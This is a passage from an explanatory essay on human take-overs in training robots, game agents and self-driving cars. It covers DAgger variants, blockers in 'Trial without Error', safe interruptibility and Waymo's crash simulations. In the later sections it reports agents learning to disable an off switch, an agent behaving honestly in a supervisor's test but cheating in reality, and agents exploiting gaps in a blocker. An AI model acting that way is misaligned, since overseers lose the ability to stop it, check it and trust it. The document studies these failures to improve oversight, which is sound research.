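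In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the program that only copied the expert often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, in this case another program, always jumped well before reaching them, so its recordings did not show how to get past an obstacle from right beside it. DAgger did much better. Mario travelled an average of 2,980 units per stage, or 3,030 if the expert had controlled some of the early play. The researchers suspect that without this help, the early rounds produced too many examples of Mario stuck in the same place. The difference is small, but it suggests that a learner stuck in one place soon stops producing useful examples.

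Compounding matters less when a learner's mistakes hardly change what comes next. In the third test, the program read handwritten words one letter at a time, using each guess to help with the next letter. A wrong guess didn't change the image of the next letter, whereas drifting changes a car's view of the road. Ordinary copying got 83.6 per cent of letters right and DAgger got 85.5 per cent.

### Letting the human decide when to take over

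A fall in a racing game does no harm, so the expert never has to step in. On a real road, DAgger would have a half-trained program drive into dangerous situations while the expert only supplied labels, even if the expert might be able to prevent a crash.

Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues point out in *HG-DAgger* (2018) that this arrangement also makes the expert's answers worse. People steer partly by feeling how the car responds, which an expert can't do when their steering has no effect. DAgger can instead switch control between expert and program at random from moment to moment, but to the expert this feels like a delay in the steering. People tend to overcorrect when steering seems delayed, and the program then learns from their overcorrections.

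In HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger), the program drives until the human judges that it has entered an unsafe situation. The human takes over, steers back to safety without interruption, and returns control. Only the human's driving during these take-overs becomes correction data.

The researchers tested this on a two-lane, one-way road with stationary cars about 30 metres apart, each in a random lane. The program had to weave between them. All versions started from the same program, trained on 10,000 examples of expert driving. Copying, DAgger and HG-DAgger then each had five more rounds of training, with about 2,000 new examples per round. HG-DAgger's last round had fewer because the expert no longer had to intervene much.

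In a simulator, HG-DAgger reduced collisions and road departures faster and more steadily than the other methods. DAgger became unstable in later rounds, when the program was in control more of the time. The researchers suspect that the apparent steering delay had by then worsened the expert's answers.

They also used a real car. The obstacles were simulated, so that hitting one did no damage, and a safety driver watched throughout. On five arrangements of obstacles, the results were:

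| Training method | Collisions | Departures from the road |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the expert | 1 | 6 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 |

Judging by their collision rates, the first two programs drove only about a kilometre each. A car that averages one collision per kilometre would have none in about 37 per cent of one-kilometre drives, so HG-DAgger's lack of collisions could be luck. Kelly and colleagues treat it only as a reason for further tests.

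The take-overs also helped the researchers estimate where the program was dangerous. They built it from several neural networks and measured how much the networks disagreed, which they called "doubt". They set a threshold based on the program's doubt when the human had taken over. In simulation, the program had about 0.6 collisions per kilometre when it started from situations below the threshold and 7.5 from those above it. This is a rough way for a machine to learn about *q*, the risk of waiting, from when a person chooses to take over.

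HG-DAgger still relies on the human's reactions. Kelly and colleagues say it does not suit tasks in which a person can't quickly recognise danger and respond. The method would not have solved the problem at Vance, where the instructor had almost no time between the student's last error and the collision.

HG-DAgger did much worse in a later comparison, *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022). On simulated roads with moving traffic, the program it trained reached its destination in only 4 per cent of tests, compared with 64 per cent for a similar method that gave extra weight to the take-overs. The researchers ran each of these methods only once, but the gap suggests that a few important take-overs can have too little effect on training when they are mixed with thousands of examples of ordinary driving.

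### Letting the program ask for help

HG-DAgger requires somebody to watch the program constantly, which becomes impractical if one person supervises several robots. In other methods, the program determines when to hand over control. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) describes several of these, including SafeDAgger, which predicts how far the program's next action will differ from the supervisor's and hands over control when the difference is large.

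Hoque and colleagues object that the size of the difference doesn't reliably indicate danger. A robot arm moving through empty space can take a very different path from a person's without harm, but a small difference matters when the arm is bringing a fork to somebody's mouth. ThriftyDAgger therefore asks for help when the situation is unfamiliar, which it measures by how much the outputs of several versions of the program differ. It also asks for help when it estimates that the program is unlikely to complete the task, even if the situation is familiar.

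The supervisor sets a budget for how often the program may request help. With a budget of 1 per cent, the program sets its two thresholds so that only the most unfamiliar 1 per cent and the riskiest 1 per cent of the situations it has already visited would have triggered a request. The program takes back control when its choice is close to the supervisor's and the estimated risk has fallen well below the level that triggers a request.

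In a study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while also doing a concentration task. Compared with the next best method, ThriftyDAgger improved people's performance on that task by 58 per cent and the robots' performance by 80 per cent.

But a budget reflects how much time the supervisor has, not how much harm a mistake could do. ThriftyDAgger measures risk as the chance of failing the task, so it treats dropping a block and injuring a person as equally bad if they are equally likely. In the rule for when to wait, it estimates something like *q* but leaves out *H*. For dangerous work, engineers would have to add the severity of the harm.

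Of these arrangements, human-initiated take-over is the one most clearly still in use in 2026. In that year's robot study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, people chose when to intervene, and recent robot systems also train on human rescues. DAgger's original form, in which the expert labels everything, is more practical when the expert is a program, as in the Mario test, because a program doesn't tire.

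### When silence counts as approval

HG-DAgger throws away everything the program did before a take-over. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, argue that this wastes information, because a human who does not step in is probably satisfied. Their method treats the program's driving as good enough while the expert leaves it alone, marks the last 15 steps before a take-over as bad, and trains the program to copy what the expert does next.

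A test on a real car, one-tenth of full size, compared how well the methods learned a sharp right turn. A program that only copied the expert still had collisions after 1,680 steps of expert driving. HG-DAgger needed 223 such steps to stop colliding. Expert Intervention Learning, the new method, needed 311 but drove more smoothly. Its score for jerky steering was 0.0135, compared with 0.0217 for HG-DAgger and 0.0114 for a human.

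The researchers attribute this to HG-DAgger having learned mainly from rescues, which are jerky. A program trained only on rescues may also become very good at recovering without learning to stay out of trouble, so it has to recover repeatedly. The stretches where the expert did not intervene give the program examples of what it should do most of the time.

British gliding instructors take over partly because a student may read their silence as approval. Expert Intervention Learning also treats a lack of intervention as approval, which is a problem when an overseer waits on purpose. If a driver notices a drift and holds back to see whether the program will correct it, the algorithm may record most of the drift as acceptable driving. A surgeon who deliberately lets a mistake happen can tell the trainee so afterwards, but a driver using this algorithm has no way to do the same unless engineers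 add one.

Spencer and colleagues also varied how readily a simulated expert took over. The program learned most slowly when the expert stepped in at the slightest fault, which kept it from reaching varied situations, or hardly ever stepped in, which gave it too little to learn from. This is one of the few direct tests of how early an overseer should act, but it covers a single simulated task, where mistakes did no harm.

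The expert's consistency also mattered. In another simulated driving task, the expert judged similar-looking situations very differently, and both Expert Intervention Learning and HG-DAgger stopped improving early. Such a program would learn poorly from hospital supervisors who allow a failure one day and prevent the same one the next.

### What a late take-over teaches

An overseer who reacts slowly can also mislead the program. Suppose the algorithm marks the last three seconds before a take-over as bad and everything earlier as good enough. A car drives straight for three seconds, then turns slightly towards the kerb and drifts. In the ninth second the program begins to steer back, but in the tenth the driver takes over. The algorithm then marks the turn towards the kerb as good enough and the correction as bad.

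| Second | What the program did | Correct label | Label it received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Drove straight | Good | Good |
| 4–6 | Turned towards the kerb and drifted | Bad | Good |
| 7–8 | Kept drifting | Bad | Bad |
| 9 | Steered back | Good | Bad |

Four of the nine labels are wrong, including the two most useful ones. The algorithm labels the turn that caused the trouble as good and the attempt to correct it as bad. If the driver had taken over at the start of the seventh second, all six labels up to then would have been right.

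Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) present a method in *RLIF* that depends less on exact labels. They point out that noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. A safety driver may slam on the brakes just before a collision, for example, but a program that copies this learns only to brake hard at the last moment. It would do better to avoid that situation.

Their method therefore penalizes take-overs by giving the step just before each one a reward of −1 and every other step a reward of 0. The program then uses reinforcement learning to collect as few penalties as possible, and it does not have to copy what the human did.

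In the kerb example, the −1 falls on the ninth second, when the program was steering back. But reinforcement learning also counts later penalties against the earlier actions that led to them. If each second's delay reduces the penalty by a tenth, the turn in the fourth second receives about −0.59. The program can therefore learn that take-overs usually follow turns towards the kerb and that steering back often prevents them, but it needs a lot of driving and a fairly consistent overseer to do so.

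Luo and colleagues tested their method on a simulated two-legged walker, with an expert that could reach only about 20 per cent of a reference score. Their method reached 103 per cent, while HG-DAgger, which copies the expert, reached 12 per cent. When the expert took over at random moments, their method reached only 19 per cent, so most of the information must have come from the timing of the take-overs.

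The simulated expert decided when to step in by using a separate score of how good each action was, an advantage that a person may lack. When the researchers made that score less accurate, the results got worse. The people in the 2026 robot study instead reacted to a lack of progress, so an algorithm that treats the last action before a take-over as the mistake would often pick the wrong action. Luo and colleagues also tried their method with a real person supervising a robot arm, which learned to fit a peg into a tight hole in about 20 minutes.

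### Programs that learn to avoid the overseer, or to rely on them

A program that loses points for every take-over can avoid them by doing nothing. When Li and colleagues gave their simulated car a fixed penalty each time the human stepped in, it learned to stay where it started and never reached its destination. They attribute this partly to late take-overs, which penalised correct actions and left the program unable to identify good driving.

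To solve this, they made the penalty depend on how much the program's action differed from the human's. If both were steering away from the kerb when the human took over, the penalty was close to zero. With this change, the car reached its destination in 83 per cent of tests on roads it had not driven before.

When the researchers removed the penalty, the car learned to drive straight towards the edge of the road, because in training the human had always taken over and driven well from there. Without the human, the car never completed a route. Flight instructors similarly worry about students who fly accurately only while somebody fixes their errors.

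In the same study, the car succeeded in 83 per cent of tests when the human stepped in often and briefly, and in 40 per cent when the human stepped in less often and drove for longer each time. The researchers ran the second version only once, and it changed both the number and the length of the take-overs, so it is unclear which change mattered.

Human oversight made the training far safer. There were about 30 collisions in the 50 minutes of training, and the human was in control for about 28 per cent of that time. A program that learned by trial and error alone performed about as well in the end, with a success rate of 82 per cent, but had almost 2,800 collisions during training. The overseen car drove more cautiously, apparently because the human usually rescued it by slowing down.

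### Avoiding a crash it never had

A program might learn to avoid crashes without crashing if a take-over can stand in for a failure. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2018) report in *Intervention Aided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Practical Policy Optimization in Navigation* that their drone did so. It had to cross a ten-metre square filled with walls and buckets in a simulator. The researchers created 100 layouts, using 90 for training and ten for testing.

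Another program, trained on records of people stepping in to protect the drone, decided when to take over. The drone lost points for each moment that it was not in control, and it also learned to copy the rescues. The researchers then removed the overseer and compared it with drones that had trained in other ways:

| How the drone learned | Test flights with a collision |
|---|---|
| Copying the expert | 40% |
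| DAgger | 24% |
| Trial and error, including collisions | 22.5% |
| Penalties for take-overs only | 42% |
| Penalties for take-overs and copying the rescues | 0% |

The claim that the drone had never experienced a collision is true only of the data used to train the program. The simulated overseer prevented only about 95 per cent of collisions while the researchers were collecting data, and they left out the flights that ended in a crash. Those crashes would have damaged a real drone.

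The zero is also less certain than it looks, because it comes from about 50 flights, in five rounds of tests on the same ten layouts. Even if the flights had been fully independent, a drone that crashed on average once in 20 flights would have had about an 8 per cent chance of completing all 50 without a collision.

Still, the experiment is good evidence that a learner can learn to avoid a failure without seeing it. The penalty for a take-over took the place of a crash, and the drone that also copied the rescues collided less often than the one that learned from real collisions.

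The substitute was not enough by itself, however. The drone that received only penalties crashed more often than the one that had experienced collisions. It did reasonably well while the overseer was present, but the overseer had always taken control near obstacles, so the drone had never learned what to do there. Learning to copy the overseer's rescues filled that gap. This suggests that early take-overs can replace the experience of failure if the learner also studies how the overseer got out of trouble.

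Wang and colleagues then trained a real drone, with a person ready to take over by remote control. The person needed to step in less and less, though still more often than in the simulator, partly because the drone's sensors were noisy and its reactions were up to 0.4 seconds late. They considered testing it without a safety pilot too dangerous, so they could not show that it would avoid collisions on its own.

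The method also works only for dangers the overseer recognises in time. A pilot who did not notice a thin wire would not take over to avoid it, so the drone could learn about wires only by hitting one.

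## Blocking disastrous actions during reinforcement learning

The drone's simulated overseer missed about one collision in twenty, which would be far too many for a machine working near people. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders and colleagues tried to train programs to play Atari games without a single catastrophe, meaning an action that the overseer would never accept. The overseer allowed every other mistake, so a program could lose every point in a game of Pong without anyone stepping in.

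### From a human overseer to an automatic one

A program's deaths in a game do no real harm, so the researchers had to choose which outcomes to count as catastrophes. They chose outcomes that a player can avoid at the last moment, which meant the overseer needed no skill at the games.

| Game | Catastrophe | What replaced a blocked action |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | Moving up |
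| Space Invaders | The player shoots its own defensive barriers | The same move without firing |
| Road Runner | The bird loses a life on the first level, mainly by touching the coyote that chases it | The program had to choose again |

Training began with a human overseeing an untrained program, or agent. Two of the researchers served as overseers, watching every frame of a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. At each step the agent proposed an action. If the action was catastrophic, the overseer blocked it, sent a safe one to the game instead, and gave the agent a penalty.

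The researchers then paused the game and trained a neural network, called the "blocker", to predict the human's decisions. The blocker replaced the human for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training, with the game running at normal speed.

The blocker scores each action by how likely the human would be to block it, and blocks any action that scores above a threshold. A single miss would be a catastrophe, so the researchers set the threshold low enough to avoid misses, even though this caused needless blocks. An overseer can start with a very low threshold and raise it until the agent is free enough to learn the game. The British gliding triggers involve the same trade-off between needless interventions and missed ones.

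### Two games without a catastrophe, and one with many

Agents trained without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, the agents in Pong and Space Invaders caused none and still learned to play well.

The Pong blocker also stopped every catastrophe when the researchers used it on other agents, including one they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. This was a demanding test, but the danger was easy to recognise because the zone is always the same strip of the screen. The blocker had to learn little more than how low the paddle was.

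Road Runner was harder because the agent could gain points from a catastrophe. If it dies at a certain moment, the game repeats part of the first level. The agent can earn more points there than on the second level, which takes a long time to master. The researchers wanted the blocker to prevent these deaths along with all others.

The first blocker kept deaths rare until the agent had played about 16 million frames. The death rate then rose almost to the level without oversight. The agent had learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The bird looks different there, which is presumably why the blocker failed.

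The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames they had used to train the blocker, then retrained it. The average death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, one-fiftieth of the 0.005 rate for an agent without oversight. At that rate, the agent still dies about 1,000 times in 10 million frames.

If a gap in a blocker leads to a reward, an agent that learns by trial and error is likely to find the gap eventually. Entering the forbidden zone in Pong earns no points, so the agent had no such reason to return to a gap. A blocker that works under these conditions may therefore fail when the disastrous action earns a reward.

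### Penalties without blocking

To find out whether blocking was necessary, the researchers trained other agents that a human blocked only for an initial period. After that, the agents were free to cause catastrophes but were penalized for them. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the total reward an agent could get in a game, so a catastrophe was never worth it. In principle, such an agent could learn to avoid catastrophes after causing a few.

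The penalties greatly reduced catastrophes. In Pong, the penalised agent caused fewer than 100 over about 16 million frames. But the rate did not appear to be falling to zero in any of the games. In Space Invaders, the software counted every reward as +1 or −1, so a penalty could not outweigh the points an agent might gain.

In Pong, the agent kept returning to the bottom of the screen because it forgot to avoid it. A neural network stores everything it has learned in the same set of numbers, which training adjusts as new experience arrives. Once the agent avoids the bottom of the screen, its new experience no longer includes penalties for going there. Adjustments made for other reasons gradually erase what it learned from those penalties, until it goes there again and has to relearn it.

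Saunders and colleagues tested this explanation by counting how often an agent still attempted a catastrophe after it had mastered Pong. The blocker stopped these attempts.

| How the agent chose actions | Attempts per game, still learning | Attempts per game, learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Partly at random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the action it rated highest | 0.079 | 0 |

Attempts at catastrophic actions fell only when the researchers switched off learning. Removing random choices did not reduce them, so randomness was not the main problem. While the usual agent kept learning, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action moved between one in a billion and three in ten.

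### What happens if the blocker goes

The same figures show that an agent that kept learning without the blocker would cause a catastrophe about once in 80 games. If engineers stopped it from learning, the rate would be about once in 330 games, or zero in this test if it also stopped choosing actions at random. Stopping the learning would make it safer to remove the blocker, but the agent could no longer adapt to anything new.

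The blocked agent learns from its penalties. It attempted a catastrophe about once every 166 frames at first, and about once every 100,000 later. But it learns only that certain actions bring a penalty. The blocker always keeps the paddle out of the forbidden zone, so if the agent ends up there after the blocker is removed, it will be in a situation it has never seen.

### How much watching a blocker needs

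The human's time is the main obstacle to using this method elsewhere. The researchers estimate it as

*C = t × ρ × N*

Here *C* is the total time the human spends watching, and *t* is the average time needed to judge one observation. *N* is the number of attempted catastrophes the blocker needs as examples, and *ρ* is the average number of observations the human must watch to see one such attempt.

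In Pong, *t* was 0.8 seconds, *ρ* was 166 and *N* was 120, so their product was about 15,900 seconds, or 4.4 hours. The total was this low because the beginner kept straying towards the forbidden zone, which produced examples quickly.

An overseer takes much more human time to train when the learner is safer, because the learner provides so few examples of danger. If the researchers had started with an agent that already avoided the zone, with *ρ* at 100,000, the human would have needed 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 seconds, or about 110 days of watching around the clock. At eight hours a day, teaching a blocker to recognise the bottom of a screen would have taken some 330 working days.

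Some dangers also appear only late in a game. In Montezuma's Revenge, where a player can die by walking off a ledge, the agents of the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge. The researchers estimated that a person would have to watch for a year or more. At the Pong rate of 0.8 seconds per frame, watching that many frames would take about two and a half years without a break.

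A blocker can still save a lot of work. In the short version of the paper, published in 2018, Saunders and colleagues report that a human labelled about 40,000 frames of Space Invaders in four hours. They say that overseeing all 5 million frames of training would have taken 125 hours, but at the labelling rate they report, it would have taken 500 hours.

Blocking can also hide dangers from the overseer. When the human stopped the Space Invaders agent from shooting the left barrier, the agent stayed to the left of it, where it received no penalties. For many games it never went near the other two barriers, so the human could not label shots at them. The researchers estimated that waiting for enough examples would have taken 70 hours, so they started some games with the agent in the middle or on the right.

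Their other suggestions for reducing the labour include using agents that look for catastrophes early in training, perhaps in a simulation, and calling the human only when the agent approaches unfamiliar territory. Frye and Feige tried a version of the second idea in *Parenting*, where an agent pauses for approval more often in surroundings it has seldom asked about. However, a program that decides when to call the overseer must never miss a new danger, and the Road Runner blocker failed to meet that same standard.

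### When stopping an agent teaches the wrong lesson

Blocking some of the Space Invaders agent's actions changed where it played. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) asked how engineers could prevent interruptions from distorting what an agent learns.

They imagine a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for the more important job of carrying a box in from outside. But it rains half the time, and when it does, a human has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, so the robot earns nothing. A trip outside is therefore worth 0.5 on average, which is less than 0.6, so the robot learns to stay indoors even on dry days, although the human only wanted to keep it out of the rain.

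The robot might also learn to avoid being stopped. If it could disable its off switch and work through the rain, each trip would again be worth 1 instead of 0.5.

Whether this happens depends on how the robot updates its estimates. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate *Q(s, a)*, the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target:

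- **Q-learning:** *r* + *γ* × (the value of the best action available next)
- **Sarsa:** *r* + *γ* × (the value of the action that actually comes next)

Here *r* is the reward just received, and *γ* is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The example is simpler if *γ* is close enough to 1 to ignore.

Stepping outside earns nothing by itself. Once outside, the robot can carry a box, worth 1, or shut down, worth 0. Q-learning uses the value of the better option, so it values stepping outside at 1, however often the human presses the button. Sarsa uses the value of the action the robot takes next, which is a shutdown half the time, so its estimate settles at 0.5. As a result, a robot trained with Q-learning goes outside, while one trained with Sarsa stays in.

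Orseau and Armstrong fix this with a small change they call Safe Sarsa. When the human interrupts, the update uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the one the human imposed. In this example the robot would have carried the box, so the estimate returns to 1.

Both solutions depend on the software recording a shutdown as an action by the robot. If it instead recorded the robot as choosing to carry a box and failing half the time, Q-learning would also assign the trip a value of 0.5.

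### What the proof assumes

Orseau and Armstrong prove that interruptions leave no lasting bias in Q-learning or Safe Sarsa. The proof assumes a world with a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, and an agent that tries every action in every situation infinitely often. It therefore describes what happens in the limit and doesn't establish how long the bias lasts.

Constant interruption would break the exploration requirement. If the human stopped the robot every time it reached the door, it would never learn what a box outside is worth. The proof therefore has the agent ignore some interruptions, though fewer as time goes on. In one of the schedules, the probability of obeying at step *t* is

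*1 − c / log t*

where *c* is a constant between 0 and 1. With *c* at 1, the agent would still ignore about one press in 14 after a million steps, and one in 21 after a billion. A smaller *c* would make it more obedient but leave it fewer chances to explore. The other schedule depends on how often the agent has visited a situation and improves faster, reaching one ignored press in 100 after 10,000 visits.

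This may be acceptable for a robot that gets wet, but not for one about to hit a pedestrian. In *Trial without Error*, the human aimed to block every catastrophic action, so the theorem does not apply. Two of the three games also used a learning method that adjusts the policy directly. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether engineers could easily make such methods safely interruptible.

The two papers also differ on what the agent should learn from an interruption. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward already describes the task correctly, so the agent should act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. Saunders and colleagues use interruptions to teach the agent something that the reward leaves out. If a robot's reward doesn't penalize falling off a cliff, a safely interruptible robot may walk over the edge as soon as the overseer leaves. Engineers therefore need to know why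 people are interrupting the agent before deciding whether it should learn from the interruptions.

### Off switches and whisky

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, tested these ideas in small simulated worlds. In one, a supervisor might stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disabled its off switch. Agents trained with Q-learning or a version of Sarsa similar to Safe Sarsa left the switch alone. Agents trained with ordinary Sarsa learned to disable it, as did those trained with an evolutionary method, which tries many policies and favours those that earn the most reward.

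The methods that left the switch alone did worse in another world, where drinking whisky earned the agent a small reward but made many of its later moves random. Agents trained with Q-learning or the modified Sarsa drank the whisky because they ignored its effect on their actions, just as they ignored the supervisor's. Agents trained with ordinary Sarsa or the evolutionary method avoided it. An agent that ignores every change to its actions will also ignore damage to itself, unless engineers record the damage as part of the world.

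In a third test, the agent could earn extra reward by exploiting a flaw in its task. Before letting it act for real, a supervisor ran its policy in a simulation to check for cheating. The evolutionary method learned to behave honestly in the simulation and cheat in reality. Q-learning cheated in both, so the supervisor kept stopping it and it earned little. Langlois and Everitt say this is arguably the better result for the overseer, because it exposes the flaw in the reward. As with the Road Runner blocker, the overseer could rely less on an imperfect check when the agent pursued reward more effectively.

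These experiments used tiny worlds and up to 100 million training steps, so they show each method's tendencies rather than how a large modern system will behave. Policy advice no longer relies on the learning method alone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that developers build override mechanisms outside an AI agent's reasoning process, where the agent cannot tamper with them.

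### Newer problems with interruption

An agent can also avoid interventions without doing its task. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft. Their automatic overseer intervened only if the craft descended too fast near the ground. An agent that learned solely to avoid interventions did so by staying away from the ground altogether.

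The simulated car that refused to leave its starting point had the same problem. The agents in *Trial without Error* had a reason to keep playing because they still earned the game's points. When no such reward is available, Pronovost and colleagues propose keeping the new policy close to an earlier one that already does the task to some extent. With this change, the craft learned to land. They used only simulated overseers, but they did test late interventions. These made the simpler method perform worse and affected theirs much less.

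Another difficulty arises when the agent gets control back. Some policies have a memory, updated at every step, that tracks things missing from the current observation. During a take-over, that memory records the results of manoeuvres that the policy didn't select. Conrad, Panda and colleagues studied this in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), using a simulated drone flying through traffic. They ran each flight twice from the same starting conditions, once with an interruption and once without.

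In 15 per cent of the pairs, the drone collided after regaining control but not in the uninterrupted flight. The researchers left out collisions during the interruption or just afterwards, so a bad overseer did not directly cause the ones they counted. Redesigning the policy to receive a signal showing when somebody else had been flying then reduced the figure to between 4 and 6 per cent.

All the policies had practised with interruptions, and none learned directly from the actions the overseer had replaced. This approach resembles Safe Sarsa, but it evidently did not solve the problem. Wiping the memory when the drone regained control made the problem worse, because it also erased useful information.

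Long take-overs did more damage than short ones. A single interruption of 20 steps turned success into failure in about 48 per cent of the pairs, compared with 30 per cent for four interruptions of five steps each. The simulated car in the previous section also learned better from brief, frequent take-overs. An overseer may therefore do better to return control promptly after dealing with the danger, though these figures come from a simplified flat world. The Pong-playing agent in *Trial without Error* had a similar kind of memory, but each block replaced only one action.

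### Whether the labour problem has eased

By late 2026, robots needed much less human correction during training, but they still needed a person to watch them. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu et al., 2026) describes a "human bottleneck", in which fatigue, slow reactions and cost limit how long people can supervise a robot. The paper's system, AutoSERL, guides the robot with a recorded demonstration instead of asking a person to correct it.

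In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) compared AutoSERL with their own system and with HIL-SERL, in which a person makes the corrections. They had a real robot arm learn five tasks, including folding a towel and plugging in a USB connector.

| System | Average human intervention rate | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 54.03% | 83.67% |
| AutoSERL | 14.29% | 73.67% |
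| UniIntervene++ | 0.77% | 89.67% |

UniIntervene++ chooses between letting the robot's policy act, steering the arm back towards a demonstration, and running a programmed routine for the task. It also withholds help at regular intervals to test what the robot can do alone, since constant help could hide how little that is. The next unaided period is longer if the robot copes several times in a row, and shorter if it strays too far or a safety stop ends the attempt.

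But a person still has to be ready to stop the arm at every moment, so they spend as long watching it whether it needs help 0.77 per cent of the time or 54 per cent. Staying alert may also get harder as emergencies become rarer. Most failures in these tasks also do little damage. As Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, restoring a robot's earlier software does not repair an object it has broken.

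An agent that asks for help could need less watching. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025), an agent that requested help learned about as well as one under continuous supervision. But the expert supervisor was a trained program, so the experiment did not test how quickly a person could respond.

With software agents, engineers can also reduce human labour by training a blocker on recordings instead of having a person watch live. *StepSafe* (2026) describes a monitor that learns by replaying recorded tasks and judging each action before it takes effect. A replay ends in failure if the monitor does not stop an unsafe action by the last step at which it could prevent the harm, and the monitor earns no credit for prevention after the harm has occurred. Engineers can reduce *ρ* in the labour formula by selecting recordings that contain more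 danger. But recordings show only what earlier agents did, and the Road Runner blocker failed after the agent discovered a way to die that the blocker had not learned to recognise from its training examples.

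## Self-driving test cars and simulating what the driver prevented

Companies that test self-driving cars on public roads usually start with a safety driver behind the wheel. The software drives, while the safety driver watches the road and takes over if a collision seems likely. Waymo, which is backed by Google's parent Alphabet, chooses safety drivers with good driving records, trains them in defensive driving and monitors them for drowsiness.

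When a careful safety driver steps in early, the developer can't tell from what happened on the road whether the software would have avoided a crash. For example, if a van pulls out at a junction and the driver brakes at once, the software might have braked half a second later and stopped in time, or it might have hit the van. The earlier safety drivers step in, the more often developers face this uncertainty.

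Developers of self-driving cars face the same problem as driving instructors and surgeons, but they have a recording of the car's sensor data and an exact copy of the learner, the driving software. The safety driver can therefore take over early, and engineers can use counterfactual simulation to work out what would have happened if the driver hadn't.

### Finishing the mistake on a computer

Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, explain how Waymo does it:

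1. Engineers take the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the take-over, along with the sensor recordings.
2. They run the driving software from that moment to see where it would have driven in the next few seconds.
3. They compare this simulated path with the recorded paths of everyone else nearby. If the paths never overlap, they count no collision.
4. If the paths do overlap, they replace the other road user's recorded movement with a model of how a person would have reacted to the simulated car.
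5. They check again for contact and estimate how badly it could have hurt someone.

The fourth step is necessary because other people reacted to what the safety driver did. Suppose the software slows for a pedestrian near a crossing. The safety driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up again, so the car behind has no reason to slow. In the simulation, the software keeps slowing and the recorded path of the car behind runs through the simulated car, though a real driver would probably have braked.

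Waymo ran the simulations with the software version that was in the car at the time. A newer version would have made the results look better, but it had already benefited from lessons drawn from these same take-overs.

The paper covers 6.1 million miles with safety drivers around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019, and 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel in 2019 and the first nine months of 2020. Waymo counted every contact, even a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. It found 47 contacts, 18 actual and 29 simulated.

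| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle hit another from behind | 14 | 2 |
| Vehicles met at an angle, mostly at junctions | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist touched a stopped Waymo car | 1 | 2 |

The safety drivers could do little when another driver ran into the back of a test car that was stopped or slowing, so most of those collisions still happened. They prevented nearly all the angled collisions, which are more dangerous. From the actual collisions alone, the software's main problem would therefore have seemed to be other drivers' poor braking.

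None of the 47 contacts was likely to cause severe injuries, and another road user had broken a rule or made an error in nearly all of them. But Schwall and colleagues caution that 6.1 million miles is too few to say much about how often serious crashes would happen.

### How much depends on other people's reactions

In the simulated head-on collision, a car was coming the wrong way down the Waymo car's lane late at night. The simulated Waymo car braked to a stop, and the other car hit it at 29 mph. This result assumes that the other driver would have done nothing to avoid the crash. Waymo thought the driver was probably impaired or very tired, which is plausible, but if the driver had swerved out of the way, there would have been no collision to count.

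Small differences in reaction time can also determine whether cars collide. For example, two cars might be travelling 25 metres apart at 45 mph, or about 20 metres per second, when the one in front brakes to a stop and the one behind then brakes equally hard. If the driver behind reacts in 1 second, the car travels 20 metres before braking and stops with 5 metres to spare. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds, the car travels 30 metres before braking and hits the one in front. Real drivers' reaction times vary by more than this, but the models in the 2020 paper gave a single response to each situation. Schwall and colleagues suggest that a future version could give each outcome a probability instead.

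Some of the simulated collisions might never have happened, and some take-overs that looked unnecessary in simulation may have prevented a crash with a distracted driver. The second kind of error is potentially more serious because it could occur in many more cases. More than 99.9 per cent of take-overs led to no simulated contact. If that figure describes the same 6.1 million miles, the safety drivers took over at least 27,000 times, and a simulation that wrongly showed no collision for only one take-over in 1,000 would have missed about as many collisions as it found. The true error rate is probably lower, since few of the take-overs were related to safety. But Waymo's models of human reactions are proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily check.

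The method works best for mistakes that play out within a few seconds. Predicting what other drivers would do over several minutes is much harder, and the 2020 analysis did not model collisions after the first impact.

Even so, simulation changes the usual trade-off between safety and learning. When an overseer takes over, the learner normally misses most of the lesson, but Waymo's engineers can recover much of it afterwards by simulating what the car would have done. They also add each take-over to a library of situations for testing later software. Flight simulators let mistakes play out safely too, but Waymo's simulations start from real events on the road.

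### The crash in Tempe

All of this assumes that the safety driver takes over. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been watching a television show on her phone.

The following times come from the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

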